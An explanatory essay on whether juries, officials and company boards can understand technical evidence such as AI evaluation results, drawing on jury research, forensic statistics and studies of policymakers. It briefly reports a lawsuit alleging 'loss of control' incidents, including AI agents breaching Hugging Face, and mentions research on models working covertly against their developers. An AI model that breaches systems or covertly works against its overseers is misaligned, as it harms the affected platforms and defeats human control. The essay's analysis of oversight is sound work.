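# How juries, policymakers and review panels understand technical evaluation results, and whether asking questions helps

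## Deciding on evidence one cannot check

Juries, legislatures, regulators and company boards often have to decide questions that depend on technical evidence most of their members could not have produced or checked. Learned Hand, later a well-known US federal judge, described the difficulty for juries in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. A court calls an expert because the jurors lack the expert's knowledge, but if a second expert contradicts the first, those same jurors have to choose between them. Hand asked how they could do so when both experts drew on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*).

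Courts once picked jurors who already knew the trade in question, or brought in skilled people whose advice the court could adopt or ignore. By Hand's day both practices had largely given way to the present one, in which the expert testifies before the jury as a witness. Hand thought this an anomaly. American evidence law all but guarantees the difficulty he described. As Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, the common law admitted expert testimony only on matters beyond the average juror's knowledge, and the federal rules of evidence adopted that requirement.

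The judge decides whether the jury hears the expert at all, but is seldom much better able than the jurors to check the evidence. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology at college. Two experts can both be sincere and well qualified while one of them is wrong, so their credentials, manner and apparent candour are not enough to tell whose evidence is right. Saks (2023) calls relying on an expert's credibility instead of judging the evidence "more of an illusion than a solution".

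### Who now receives AI evaluation results

As of December 2026, a growing number of people outside the courts are in the position of Hand's jurors because they have to act on the results of tests of AI systems. An evaluation result is the reported outcome of such a test and the conditions under which the testers ran it. Here, "panel" means any group of non-experts that must decide on technical evidence, whether a jury, committee, board or review group.

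Regulators in Illinois may soon have to act on evidence they cannot fully check. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor with demonstrated competence to check whether it has met its duties. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, while the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General get the auditor's report with redactions. The agency also receives a summary, normally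 every three months, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The public gets summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new model. The officials who may have to act on the evidence therefore see less of it than the auditors, who are best able to check it.

The Act's future depends partly on Congress. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed on November 19 that state laws should stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may pursue a rewritten bill without her Republican co-author.

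The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, gives company directors responsibility for acting on evaluation results. Each company is to engage an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board is to receive reports from the auditor and an internal team, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so directors at different companies may get reports that nobody can compare. The arrangement is mostly not yet in place. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration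 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Federal agencies that use AI have a similar task on a smaller scale. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe April 2025 rules from the White House budget office that require agencies to test a "high-impact" system before using it and to write an assessment of its benefits and risks. A reviewer inside the agency, independent of the project, then looks for gaps. Private buyers have no such rule. The paper also describes a law school, with its own AI committee, whose draft licence for a new AI product forbade any "test or review" of it. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations.

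Legislators and courts deal with what happens after something has gone wrong. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that its planned work includes assessing the causes of AI incidents for Congress. The same month, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", including the summer breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the case reaches trial, experts may well disagree in front of a judge or jury about what the agents did and why, which would be close to Hand's original problem.

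Even specialist outside auditors and their readers face evidence they cannot check. In November OpenAI gave four evaluation organisations access to its internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction limits what readers can assess. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A director or regulator could therefore read a conclusion without the evidence for it, and would have to decide how far to trust the people who saw that evidence.

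### Four things that "understanding" can mean

There are at least four ways to check whether members of these panels understood the evidence they heard, and they can give different results.

The simplest way to find out whether people understood evidence is to ask them. This measures felt understanding, or how well people say they understood, rather than comprehension, which is how well they answer questions about the evidence and what follows from it. For example, members of a board committee might rate their own understanding at 4 out of 10 before a briefing and 8 out of 10 after it, while their average score on a ten-question test stays at 5. An organiser who used only a feedback form would think the briefing had succeeded, even though the members' comprehension had not improved.

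People who score well on a comprehension test may still not use what they know when they judge evidence. Sensitivity means giving more weight to strong evidence than to weak evidence. A committee member may correctly recall that one safety test consisted of 20 runs and another of 2,000, and still find the two equally convincing. She understands the figures but is not sensitive to the size of a test.

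Scepticism, which here means giving less weight to all evidence, strong and weak alike, is easy to mistake for sensitivity. A panel might hear two claims, one backed by strong evidence and the other by weak evidence. Before any questioning, its members think the first claim is 70% likely to be true and the second 40%. The invented figures below show two ways a round of questions might change their minds.

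| | Belief in the claim with strong evidence | Belief in the claim with weak evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before questioning | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| After, if the panel grew sceptical | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| After, if the panel grew sensitive | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

The sceptical panel believes every claim less but distinguishes strong claims from weak ones no better than before. The result is nearly the same when belief is expressed as odds. A belief of 70% is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33, and a belief of 40% is odds of about 0.67, so the panel's initial odds for the strong claim are 3.5 times its odds for the weak one. Scepticism raises that ratio only slightly, to about 3.7, whereas sensitivity doubles it to 7.

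An experiment that used only the weak evidence could not distinguish the two panels, because belief falls from 40% to 25% in both. A study needs both a strong and a weak version of the evidence to show that questioning made people more discerning.

Too much scepticism can be a worse error than too much trust, although it can look more prudent. Suppose that over many such cases, 70% of claims with strong evidence turn out to be true, and 25% of those with weak evidence. A panel at first gives the weakly supported claims a 40% chance of being true, which is 15 points too high. After becoming more sceptical, it correctly gives them 25%, but it gives the strongly supported claims 55%, which is 15 points too low. The second error is worse if the strongly supported claim is that a system is dangerous, because the panel then underestimates the danger.

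Accuracy, the last of the four measures, is whether the panel reached the right answer. It should be measured alongside calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose two panels each decide ten cases and get seven right. Members of the first say they are 70% sure each time, and members of the second say 95%. The panels are equally accurate, but anyone who relied on the second panel's confidence would expect too few errors. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a panel that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and says it is 50% sure is perfectly calibrated.

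Accuracy matters most, but it is the hardest of these things to measure. Hans observes that many trials have no single correct verdict, because the outcome also depends on whom the jurors believe and how they interpret the facts. Researchers have instead asked presiding judges what they would have decided. In the best-known study of this kind, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil trials. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though, because judges can also be wrong about science. Accuracy is also hard to measure for boards that decide on AI systems, because if they hold a system back, nobody learns what it would have done.

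People can also make accurate decisions when they understand the evidence poorly. Hans recounts a trade secrets case, described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors. Lempert still found their preferred verdicts sensible, with one exception, because a fair decision did not require a scientist's grasp of the evidence. Hans concludes that, in general, a jury needs to understand only enough of the testimony to apply it to the case. This offers a board committee some reassurance, provided that somebody has worked out how much understanding its decision requires.

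### Forms of questioning

When a panel may not have understood a result, the usual remedy is to let somebody ask questions. This should help, because a question can fill a gap the speaker did not know the listener had, or expose a weak point the speaker would rather pass over. The main reason to doubt this is that people cannot ask about information they do not know is missing. A director who reads that a system passed 500 test runs out of 500 can ask how long the runs took. To ask how hard the testers tried to make the system fail, she must already know that testers differ in this.

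Some rules reduce the problem. The Illinois Act requires developers who redact a document to describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Readers then know that information is missing and roughly what kind, but they get no such notice about tests that were never run.

In panel questioning, decision-makers ask their own questions, either directly or through a chair or judge. The best argument for this is that only they know where they stopped following. But people who are confused may be embarrassed to say so, and one confident member can use up the time. The answer also usually comes from the person whose claim is in question, and a fluent reply could well make listeners feel they understand more when they don't.

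In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness while the panel only listens. Saks lists it among the law's tools against misleading experts. The lawyer has had months to prepare, often with an expert's help, and has a strong motive to find flaws that a juror would miss. But a lawyer who wants to win will attack sound evidence as readily as unsound, so cross-examination is likely to make the panel sceptical either way, unless its members can tell a damaging answer from an awkward one. The lawyer also doesn't know which step confused a particular juror. Cross-examination needs an opposing side, which a board usually lacks. An auditor of the kind that the White House Accord provides for assesses the company's controls, which is different from arguing the opposing case.

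Opposing experts partly solve the problem of the question nobody knew to ask, since a second specialist can see what the first left out and tell the panel. But the panel then faces Hand's question again. In the American litigation over the weed killer Roundup, experts have repeatedly disagreed in front of juries about whether the product caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Hans reports that some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, and that one of the judges wrote after a trial that there was credible evidence on both sides. Jurors in that position may weigh the two arguments on their merits, go by who seemed more trustworthy, or conclude that if experts disagree then nobody knows.

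The newest form of questioning is conversation with an AI system. A panel member can ask it as many questions as she likes in private, however simple, without embarrassment or time pressure. But she can still miss a point she doesn't think to ask about, unless the system's answers include it, and she can check those answers no better than she could check the expert's. The arrangement is weaker still if the system comes from the company whose product was tested.

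## Where jurors and judges go wrong with scientific evidence

Questions can help a panel only if they address mistakes the panel makes. Most of what researchers know about those mistakes comes from courts, and much of it concerns the random match probability, which is the chance that a person picked at random would match the trace found at the scene. For example, if a DNA expert testifies that a suspect matches blood on a broken window and that the random match probability is 1%, about one in a hundred unrelated people would also match.

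### What a 1% match is worth

Suppose the blood came from either the suspect or one of 10,000 other people in the town, each equally likely to be the source before testing. The suspect is certain to match if he left it, and about 100 of the others will match by coincidence. Only one of these roughly 101 people is the source, so the chance that it is the suspect is about 1 in 101, or 1%.

Many people who hear this evidence think the chance is 99%. They have confused the chance that an innocent person would match, which is 1%, with the chance that a matching person is innocent, which in this town is about 99%. Lawyers and psychologists call this the prosecutor's fallacy. (Strictly, the calculation is about who left the blood. A man can bleed on a window without being the burglar.)

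The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite mistake of concluding that the match proves nothing because 100 other townspeople would also match. The match rules out about 9,900 people and raises the probability that it was the suspect about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 101. It is weak evidence alone but may be decisive when combined with other evidence.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that the suspect is the source after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. Here it is 100, because a match is certain if the suspect is the source and has a 1% chance if someone else is.

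| Other evidence in the case | Odds before the match | Odds after the match | Chance the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; 10,000 others are equally likely | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Only 500 others were in the area that night | 1 to 500 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Only 20 others could get into the yard | 1 to 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The suspect is already as likely as not to be the source | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

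Other evidence can also count in the suspect's favour. If an alibi cut the odds in the third row tenfold, to 1 to 200, the match would raise them only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The prosecutor's fallacy gives the right answer only in the last row. Anyone who commits it is in effect assuming that the suspect had a 50% chance of being the source before the laboratory test.

If the random match probability were 1 in a million, the town would probably contain no coincidental match, and the suspect would have about a 99% chance of being the source even without other evidence. But laboratory error and planted evidence can also incriminate an innocent person, and *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) includes both in its model. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, then under the paper's formula a reported match has a likelihood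 ratio of about 1,000, however rare the profile. The expert's figure of 1 in a million covers only coincidence, which is a much smaller risk here than laboratory error.

### How people use the numbers

Thompson and Newman gave 541 American adults, recruited online, a written case about a man accused of a sexual assault in the victim's home. He had been near the scene, but he did not fit her first description of the attacker and had a seemingly credible alibi. When the forensic tests were inconclusive, 3.6% of participants voted to convict. They then learned that the man's DNA, or in other versions his shoe, was consistent with a trace from the bathroom. This evidence was either moderate, with a random match probability of 1 in 100, or very strong, at 1 in a million. The expert gave its strength as a random match probability, as a likelihood ratio or in words such as "moderate support".

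Afterwards participants judged whether several statements were correct interpretations of the testimony. Nearly two thirds (63.6%) accepted at least one version of the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy, and 49.1% accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. More than a quarter accepted both, although the first overstates the evidence against the defendant and the second understates it. Participants had to answer factual questions about the case correctly before they could continue, so they had been paying some attention. They also rated their own understanding of the forensic evidence at an average of 6.03 out of 7, so asking them how well they had followed it would have revealed almost nothing.

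Verdicts varied with which errors participants accepted. Among those who accepted only the error that favours the prosecution, 32% convicted, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the error that favours the defence and 15% of those who accepted neither. The errors may not have changed anyone's vote, since people already convinced of guilt may agree more readily with any statement that makes the evidence sound strong.

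The prosecutor's fallacy may also be rarer than these figures suggest. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and found that the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. When experimenters show people a fallacious statement and ask whether it is correct, large majorities often say yes. When experimenters instead ask for the odds of guilt before and after the evidence, and check whether the answer matches what the fallacy would produce, the rates are between 2% and 17% in the two studies that allow the comparison. The difference is possibly due to wording, since Thompson and Newman's participants tended to accept whichever fallacious statement sounded most like what their expert had said, and some may have missed how it differed. The lower rates are probably the better guide to how often people commit the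 fallacy unprompted. The higher ones are still worrying, because lawyers do put such statements to juries.

People appear to give scientific evidence too little weight more often than too much. Researchers can measure this by dividing a person's odds after hearing the evidence by their odds before, which gives the likelihood ratio the person in effect used. Someone whose odds move from 1:10 to 1:2 has treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 5. In the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people who heard a likelihood ratio of 1 million often behaved as if it were less than 10.

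Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask the question. When Thompson and Newman's participants had to write down odds, half of them treated the evidence as multiplying the odds by 1.5 or less. Those who ticked a box on a scale, where each step multiplied the odds by about ten, treated the evidence as multiplying them by between 10 and 100. People may find it easier to tick "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to think of the number themselves. Morrison and colleagues instead suspect that participants pick a position on the scale without much regard for the figures printed there.

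Some of the discounting is also reasonable. A juror who suspects laboratory error should give a match less weight than the expert's figure implies. To check for this, Thompson and Newman asked participants to estimate the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence, then worked out how much the evidence should have shifted each person's view given those estimates. On the tick-box scale, people who heard DNA evidence shifted by about the right amount, but people who heard shoeprint evidence gave it roughly a thirtieth of the weight that their own estimates justified. The risk of error doesn't explain that gap, and Thompson and Newman suggest that the technique's general reputation made shoeprints seem weak. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* cites a more radical defence of such jurors by Lund and Iyer (2024), who argue that Bayesian reasoning never required anyone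 to adopt another person's likelihood ratio, and that an expert's job is to help listeners form their own. That argument would excuse a juror who disagrees with the expert, but hardly one who gives the evidence less weight than their own estimates justify.

Courts and legal scholars have at times worried more that jurors will give forensic evidence too much weight than too little. Thompson et al. report in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe feared jurors would mistake the random match probability for the chance of innocence, and that his arguments led the Minnesota Supreme Court to exclude such figures for a time. Thompson and Newman report that jurors from a county pool did overvalue DNA evidence when the match probability was 1 in a trillion but the risk of laboratory error was high. Excluding the match probability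 to prevent this also makes it harder for jurors to tell a strong match from a weak one.

### Whether better wording helps

If people misread one format, an expert could switch to another, since even small changes affect how people judge a number. Hans reports that a match probability of .001 impresses people more than "1 in 1,000", perhaps because they focus on the small decimal in the first and on the 1 in the second. Both express the same probability, so a lawyer can choose whichever suits the client.

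The choice between numbers and words is harder. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, only 26% of people who heard a verbal description accepted a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, against 78% of those who heard a random match probability and 86% of those who heard a likelihood ratio. This difference is weak evidence for using words, because the fallacious statements contained numbers and so sounded unfamiliar to people who had heard only a verbal description. In a later study that Morrison and colleagues describe, 84% of people who heard verbal descriptions failed to spot the fallacy.

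When an expert says that a finding offers "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, many people become less inclined to believe in guilt, although even weak support should move them slightly towards it. Morrison and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which 64% of participants who heard the phrase moved away from guilt, compared with 13% of those who heard a number. Showing participants the whole scale, with "weak" as the lowest of several grades of support, reduced the 64% to 32%.

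A format should also make people sensitive to the strength of the evidence. When the DNA and shoeprint results in Thompson and Newman's study were pooled, conviction rates rose with the strength of the evidence if the expert used random match probabilities, but not if he used likelihood ratios or words. The advantage of match probabilities is uncertain, because it disappeared when participants gave their estimates on the tick-box scale.

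Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort likelihood ratios into two classes, big and small, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment they reviewed, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect on belief as each other, and ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 also had about the same effect as one another. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes an earlier experiment, by Garrett and colleagues in 2018, with a program that scores fingerprint comparisons. Jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints did not differ significantly across ratios from 10 to 100,000. That does not fit well with the two-class idea, because the range crosses the supposed boundary. Both findings suggest, however, that people miss much of the information in a likelihood ratio.

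Morrison and colleagues report a 2025 test of whether explaining likelihood ratios helps people understand them. Some participants watched a video of expert testimony that included an explanation, and others saw the testimony without it. Among participants whose answers were unambiguous, 3% of those who saw the explanation updated their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 0.7% of those who did not, and 13% committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17%. The researchers did not find either difference convincing. Morrison and colleagues conclude that no study has yet shown which format is best.

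An expert can also say how often the method goes wrong. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 mock jurors a written robbery case with a single link to the defendant, either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint. Among people who heard fingerprint evidence, information about error rates cut those odds by about two thirds. If 60% would otherwise have voted guilty, a reduction of that size would lower the figure to about 32%. The information made no clear difference to people who heard the voice comparison, presumably because they already doubted it.

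An error rate may therefore be most useful where a panel trusts a method too much. But Garrett and colleagues also found that giving jurors an error rate did not reduce guilty votes when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match. Perhaps the ratio had already conveyed some doubt, or perhaps jurors struggled to combine two unfamiliar figures and ignored one. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, though the answer matters to anyone planning to present both figures together.

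### Noticing a flawed study

Much scientific evidence depends on how researchers ran a study, and the numbers are little help to someone who cannot judge that. For example, an expert might testify that 12 of 100 rats exposed to a weed killer developed tumours. That result is much less alarming if 11 of 100 unexposed rats developed them too. The unexposed rats are the control group, and without them nobody can tell whether the weed killer had any effect.

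According to a 2024 National Science Foundation report that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could correctly identify the value of a control group, and 50% could recognise a scientific hypothesis. The first figure is less worrying for a group than for one person deciding alone. If jurors were a random sample of adults, a jury of twelve would include about seven people who understood the value of a control group, and only about one jury in 60,000 would have none. A committee of five chosen the same way would have none about 1% of the time.

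However, it is easier to know what a control group is for than to notice that a study lacks one. The survey question raises the subject, but an expert describing a study without a control group has no reason to mention it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well jurors do unprompted. Hans describes one by Levett and Kovera, in which community members read testimony based on either good or poor research and recognised the difference in quality. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, cite three other studies as evidence that jurors and judges both have difficulty telling sound science from flawed. Their success may depend on the flaw, since a listener might notice that a comparison is missing but overlook a subtler bias in the procedure because the account sounds complete.

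People also misjudge what a figure covers. In Thompson and Newman's case, the expert conceded under cross-examination that his number reflected only the chance of a coincidental match. Participants still thought laboratory error was less likely when the reported match was rarer. They seem to have made the natural mistake of treating the number as a measure of the whole procedure's reliability.

### Credentials and satisfying explanations

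Listeners who cannot follow the content may judge the speaker instead. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on cues such as an expert's credentials, from slower thinking about the substance. Hans warns that jurors may fall back on fast thinking when testimony becomes hard to grasp. Gittings and colleagues cite the usual reference, a 1996 study by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, along with later work, as evidence that jurors rely more on impressive credentials as the science becomes more complex. They also include it among the few studies that varied the difficulty of an expert's language, which found no consistent advantage for simpler testimony. Difficult language therefore seems to do harm mainly by making listeners rely on the expert's credentials.

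Someone with a doctorate in genetics is more likely to be right about DNA than someone without one, but credentials cannot settle a dispute between two qualified experts.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that credentials matter less than older work indicated. In three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants, Gittings and colleagues presented an expert on touch DNA, the traces people leave by handling things. They varied whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, had handled the evidence directly, and was a man or a woman. None of these consistently changed the verdict. How satisfying participants found the explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed and, through that, of the verdict.

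This is better than judging experts by their credentials, but it doesn't solve the main problem, because an expert with weak evidence and a gift for explanation could still do well. Gittings and colleagues define satisfaction as a person's own sense of having received a good explanation, whether or not a specialist would agree. That is close to felt understanding, which was high among Thompson and Newman's participants even though they accepted both fallacies. The causal direction is also uncertain in the first two studies, which only measured satisfaction, because a juror who has decided to convict may look back on the prosecution's expert as satisfying. The third study also varied the explanation itself, which is a stronger design. Gittings and colleagues sensibly conclude that lawyers should hire experts who communicate well, but a panel has reason to be wary of the same advice.

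### Seeing what one already believes

According to the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, whose account Hans summarises, jurors build a story as the trial goes on instead of adding up evidence piece by piece. They fit new evidence into the story and may disregard what does not fit. A probability has no obvious place in a story, which may be one reason people underuse it.

How jurors handle scientific evidence also depends on their existing beliefs and attitudes. Hans cites an experiment by Schklar and Diamond in which mock jurors' beliefs about laboratory mistakes and tampering affected the weight they gave a DNA match. In a mock trial on mitochondrial DNA run by Hans and her colleagues, people with more reservations about science understood the evidence less well, while enthusiasm for science made no difference.

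Wanting a particular outcome has a stronger effect. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, people blamed a speeding driver more for the same accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide his parents' anniversary present. People treat research in a similar way. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, only one of which found that it deterred crime. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and their views moved further apart after reading both.

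Some of this is defensible. Anyone with good grounds for a belief should look harder at a study that contradicts it, since surprising results are more often mistaken. But two people who disagree should not usually both become more confident after reading the same mixed evidence, and education does not seem to prevent this. Hans describes a study of climate change in which people with greater scientific literacy were more biased in judging the evidence. They may be better at finding fault with evidence they dislike. A well-educated panel would understand more, but it might be no fairer if its members all wanted the same answer.

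### What can be said for juries

Judges, the obvious alternative to juries, share many of these weaknesses. Few federal judges studied science at college. Hans cites research in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people, and another study in which state judges and law students rated social science more highly when its results matched their views on capital punishment. Morrison and colleagues say that judges have misunderstood likelihood ratios in many rulings, and call *R v T*, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, an infamous example. Professional experience seems to help a little. In a 1998 study that Morrison and colleagues review, criminal-justice professionals accepted statements containing the prosecutor's fallacy 15% of the time, compared with 32% for forensic-science students and 69% for students of forensic medicine.

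This complicates the best-known evidence for juries, their 78% rate of agreement with judges. Some of that agreement could also be due to chance. If judge and jury each ignored the evidence and convicted at random in 75% of cases, they would still agree 62.5% of the time.

Hans points out that judges and juries disagree about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. If difficult evidence confused jurors but not judges, disagreement should rise with complexity. When they do disagree, the evidence is usually ambiguous enough to justify either verdict, and in criminal cases the jury is more often the one that acquits, apparently because it demands more proof. Studies also regularly find that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than anything else about a case. Judges and jurors may still share some misunderstandings, but these findings make it unlikely that juries are so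 confused that they vote at random.

Deliberation may explain part of the difference between jurors in experiments, who often decide alone, and real juries. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied video recordings of 50 civil juries in Arizona. The jurors discussed experts' credentials, but they also tried to work out whether the experts' claims were accurate. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

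Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen long or technically difficult trials that scholars or journalists had already examined closely, including disputes over asbestos, polluted groundwater, junk bonds and antitrust. He rated the defensibility of the verdict as high or moderate in eleven cases and low in two. The sample is small and not random, and the ratings are one scholar's judgement.

In the asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had the lung disease asbestosis to different degrees. Their expert testified that the disease was progressive, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The defence called no one to explain that the disease varies from person to person. In the groundwater case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant. His answer was confusing, so they came up with their own interpretation, which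 was wrong. They gave inconsistent answers on the form, and a court overturned the decision.

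## How policymakers and official committees read technical results

Officials ought to find technical evidence easier to understand than jurors do, because most read reports for work and many know the subject or have staff who can explain a table. Several research teams have tested how well politicians and civil servants read evidence, either by giving them figures with one correct interpretation or by randomly varying the strength of the evidence.

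### The same table under a political label

Danish city councils decide whether to run services such as schools and road maintenance themselves or pay private firms to do it, and Danish parties disagree about which is better. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 Danish councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Councillors first gave their views on public and private provision. Some later saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school performed better.

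| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied (not shown to councillors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| School B | 47 | 9 | 84% |

School B did better, but anyone who looks only at the number of satisfied parents will choose School A.

When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures for a "public school" and a "private school", and a parallel experiment used road maintenance. With these labels, councillors whose views best fitted the figures were right an estimated 84% to 98% of the time, compared with only 38% to 61% for those whose views conflicted with them most. The effect of the labels was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey showed a similar bias.

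Difficulty with percentages cannot explain this, because the arithmetic was the same under both sets of labels. Perhaps councillors noticed the larger number first, stopped there if they liked the answer it suggested, and did the division only if they didn't. Some may have answered from general experience of public and private schools, which would be sensible in real life, although they had been asked to go by the figures. Their answers had no consequences, so some may have treated a question of fact as a chance to express an opinion.

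Baekgaard and colleagues found that giving councillors more evidence mostly helped those who already agreed with it. They showed councillors a table of two rehabilitation providers' success rates, with one, three or five lines, each for a different kind of injury. On every line, the better provider succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%. When the private provider was better, the strongest supporters of private provision improved from 77% correct with one line to 92% with five. The strongest supporters of public provision went from about 49% to 42%, a fall that could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 28 points to 50. It grew by about as much when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant.

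Having to explain a judgement to others reduces several biases in students and ordinary citizens, and Baekgaard and colleagues propose testing whether it does the same for politicians. It might not, because politicians answer to voters who elected them for their views and may punish them for changing their minds.

The subject of a table also affected how accurately civil servants read it, although they are supposed to be more neutral. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, using a table with the same kind of trap. Of those told that the figures came from a skin cream trial, 65% interpreted the table correctly. Of those told that the figures showed what happened to the incomes of the poorest 40% in places that raised the minimum wage, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing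 between the two possible answers.

Political views explain part of this difference. When the table showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, staff who most favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than staff with neutral views. When it showed the opposite, those who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so. Views on equality made no difference to how people read the skin cream table. But these effects are much smaller than the 20-point drop in accuracy. The minimum-wage description was more complicated, so some staff may have lost track of what the numbers meant.

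The politicians seem to have been more biased than the civil servants, though the topics and surveys differed too much for a firm conclusion. Civil servants' accuracy differed by roughly 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the equality scale, compared with up to 51 points for the Danish councillors.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can influence officials even when they have no political reason to prefer one answer. Banuri and colleagues asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. 22% chose the gamble. Other staff read the same options described in terms of deaths, with the safe treatment leaving 8,000 people dead, and 65% of them chose the gamble.

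If everyone who isn't saved dies, the two descriptions are equivalent. The version about saving lives left this out, so some readers may have assumed that the other 8,000 would recover without treatment. That ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Most people chose the safe treatment, even though the ambiguity should have made it look less valuable by comparison.

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. At a staff retreat, 81 economists from the UK department answered the questions alone in the morning, and nearly all answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, but the effect of wording on the treatment choice did not shrink. Discussion would plausibly help more with the table, because someone who has found the right answer can show a colleague the calculation. However, nobody answered twice alone for comparison, so the improvement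 may have come from seeing the question a second time.

### How precise a result is

Officials often have to decide how much a new study should change their minds, and that depends partly on how precise the study is. Researchers usually report precision as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that is wider when the study is less precise.

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a new study puts the effect at 5. Under Bayes' rule, with the usual bell-shaped uncertainty, she should move a fraction *k* of the way towards the new result:

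*k* = (variance of her belief) ÷ (variance of her belief + variance of the study's estimate)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures uncertainty. If her belief and the study both have a standard deviation of 1 point, *k* is 1/2 and her new estimate should be 4. If the study's standard deviation is 2 points, *k* is 1/5 and her new estimate should be only 3.4. An official who ignored the confidence interval would change her estimate by the same amount in both cases.

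Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how new results changed the beliefs of 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff or researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw two new results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and then assigned the probabilities again.

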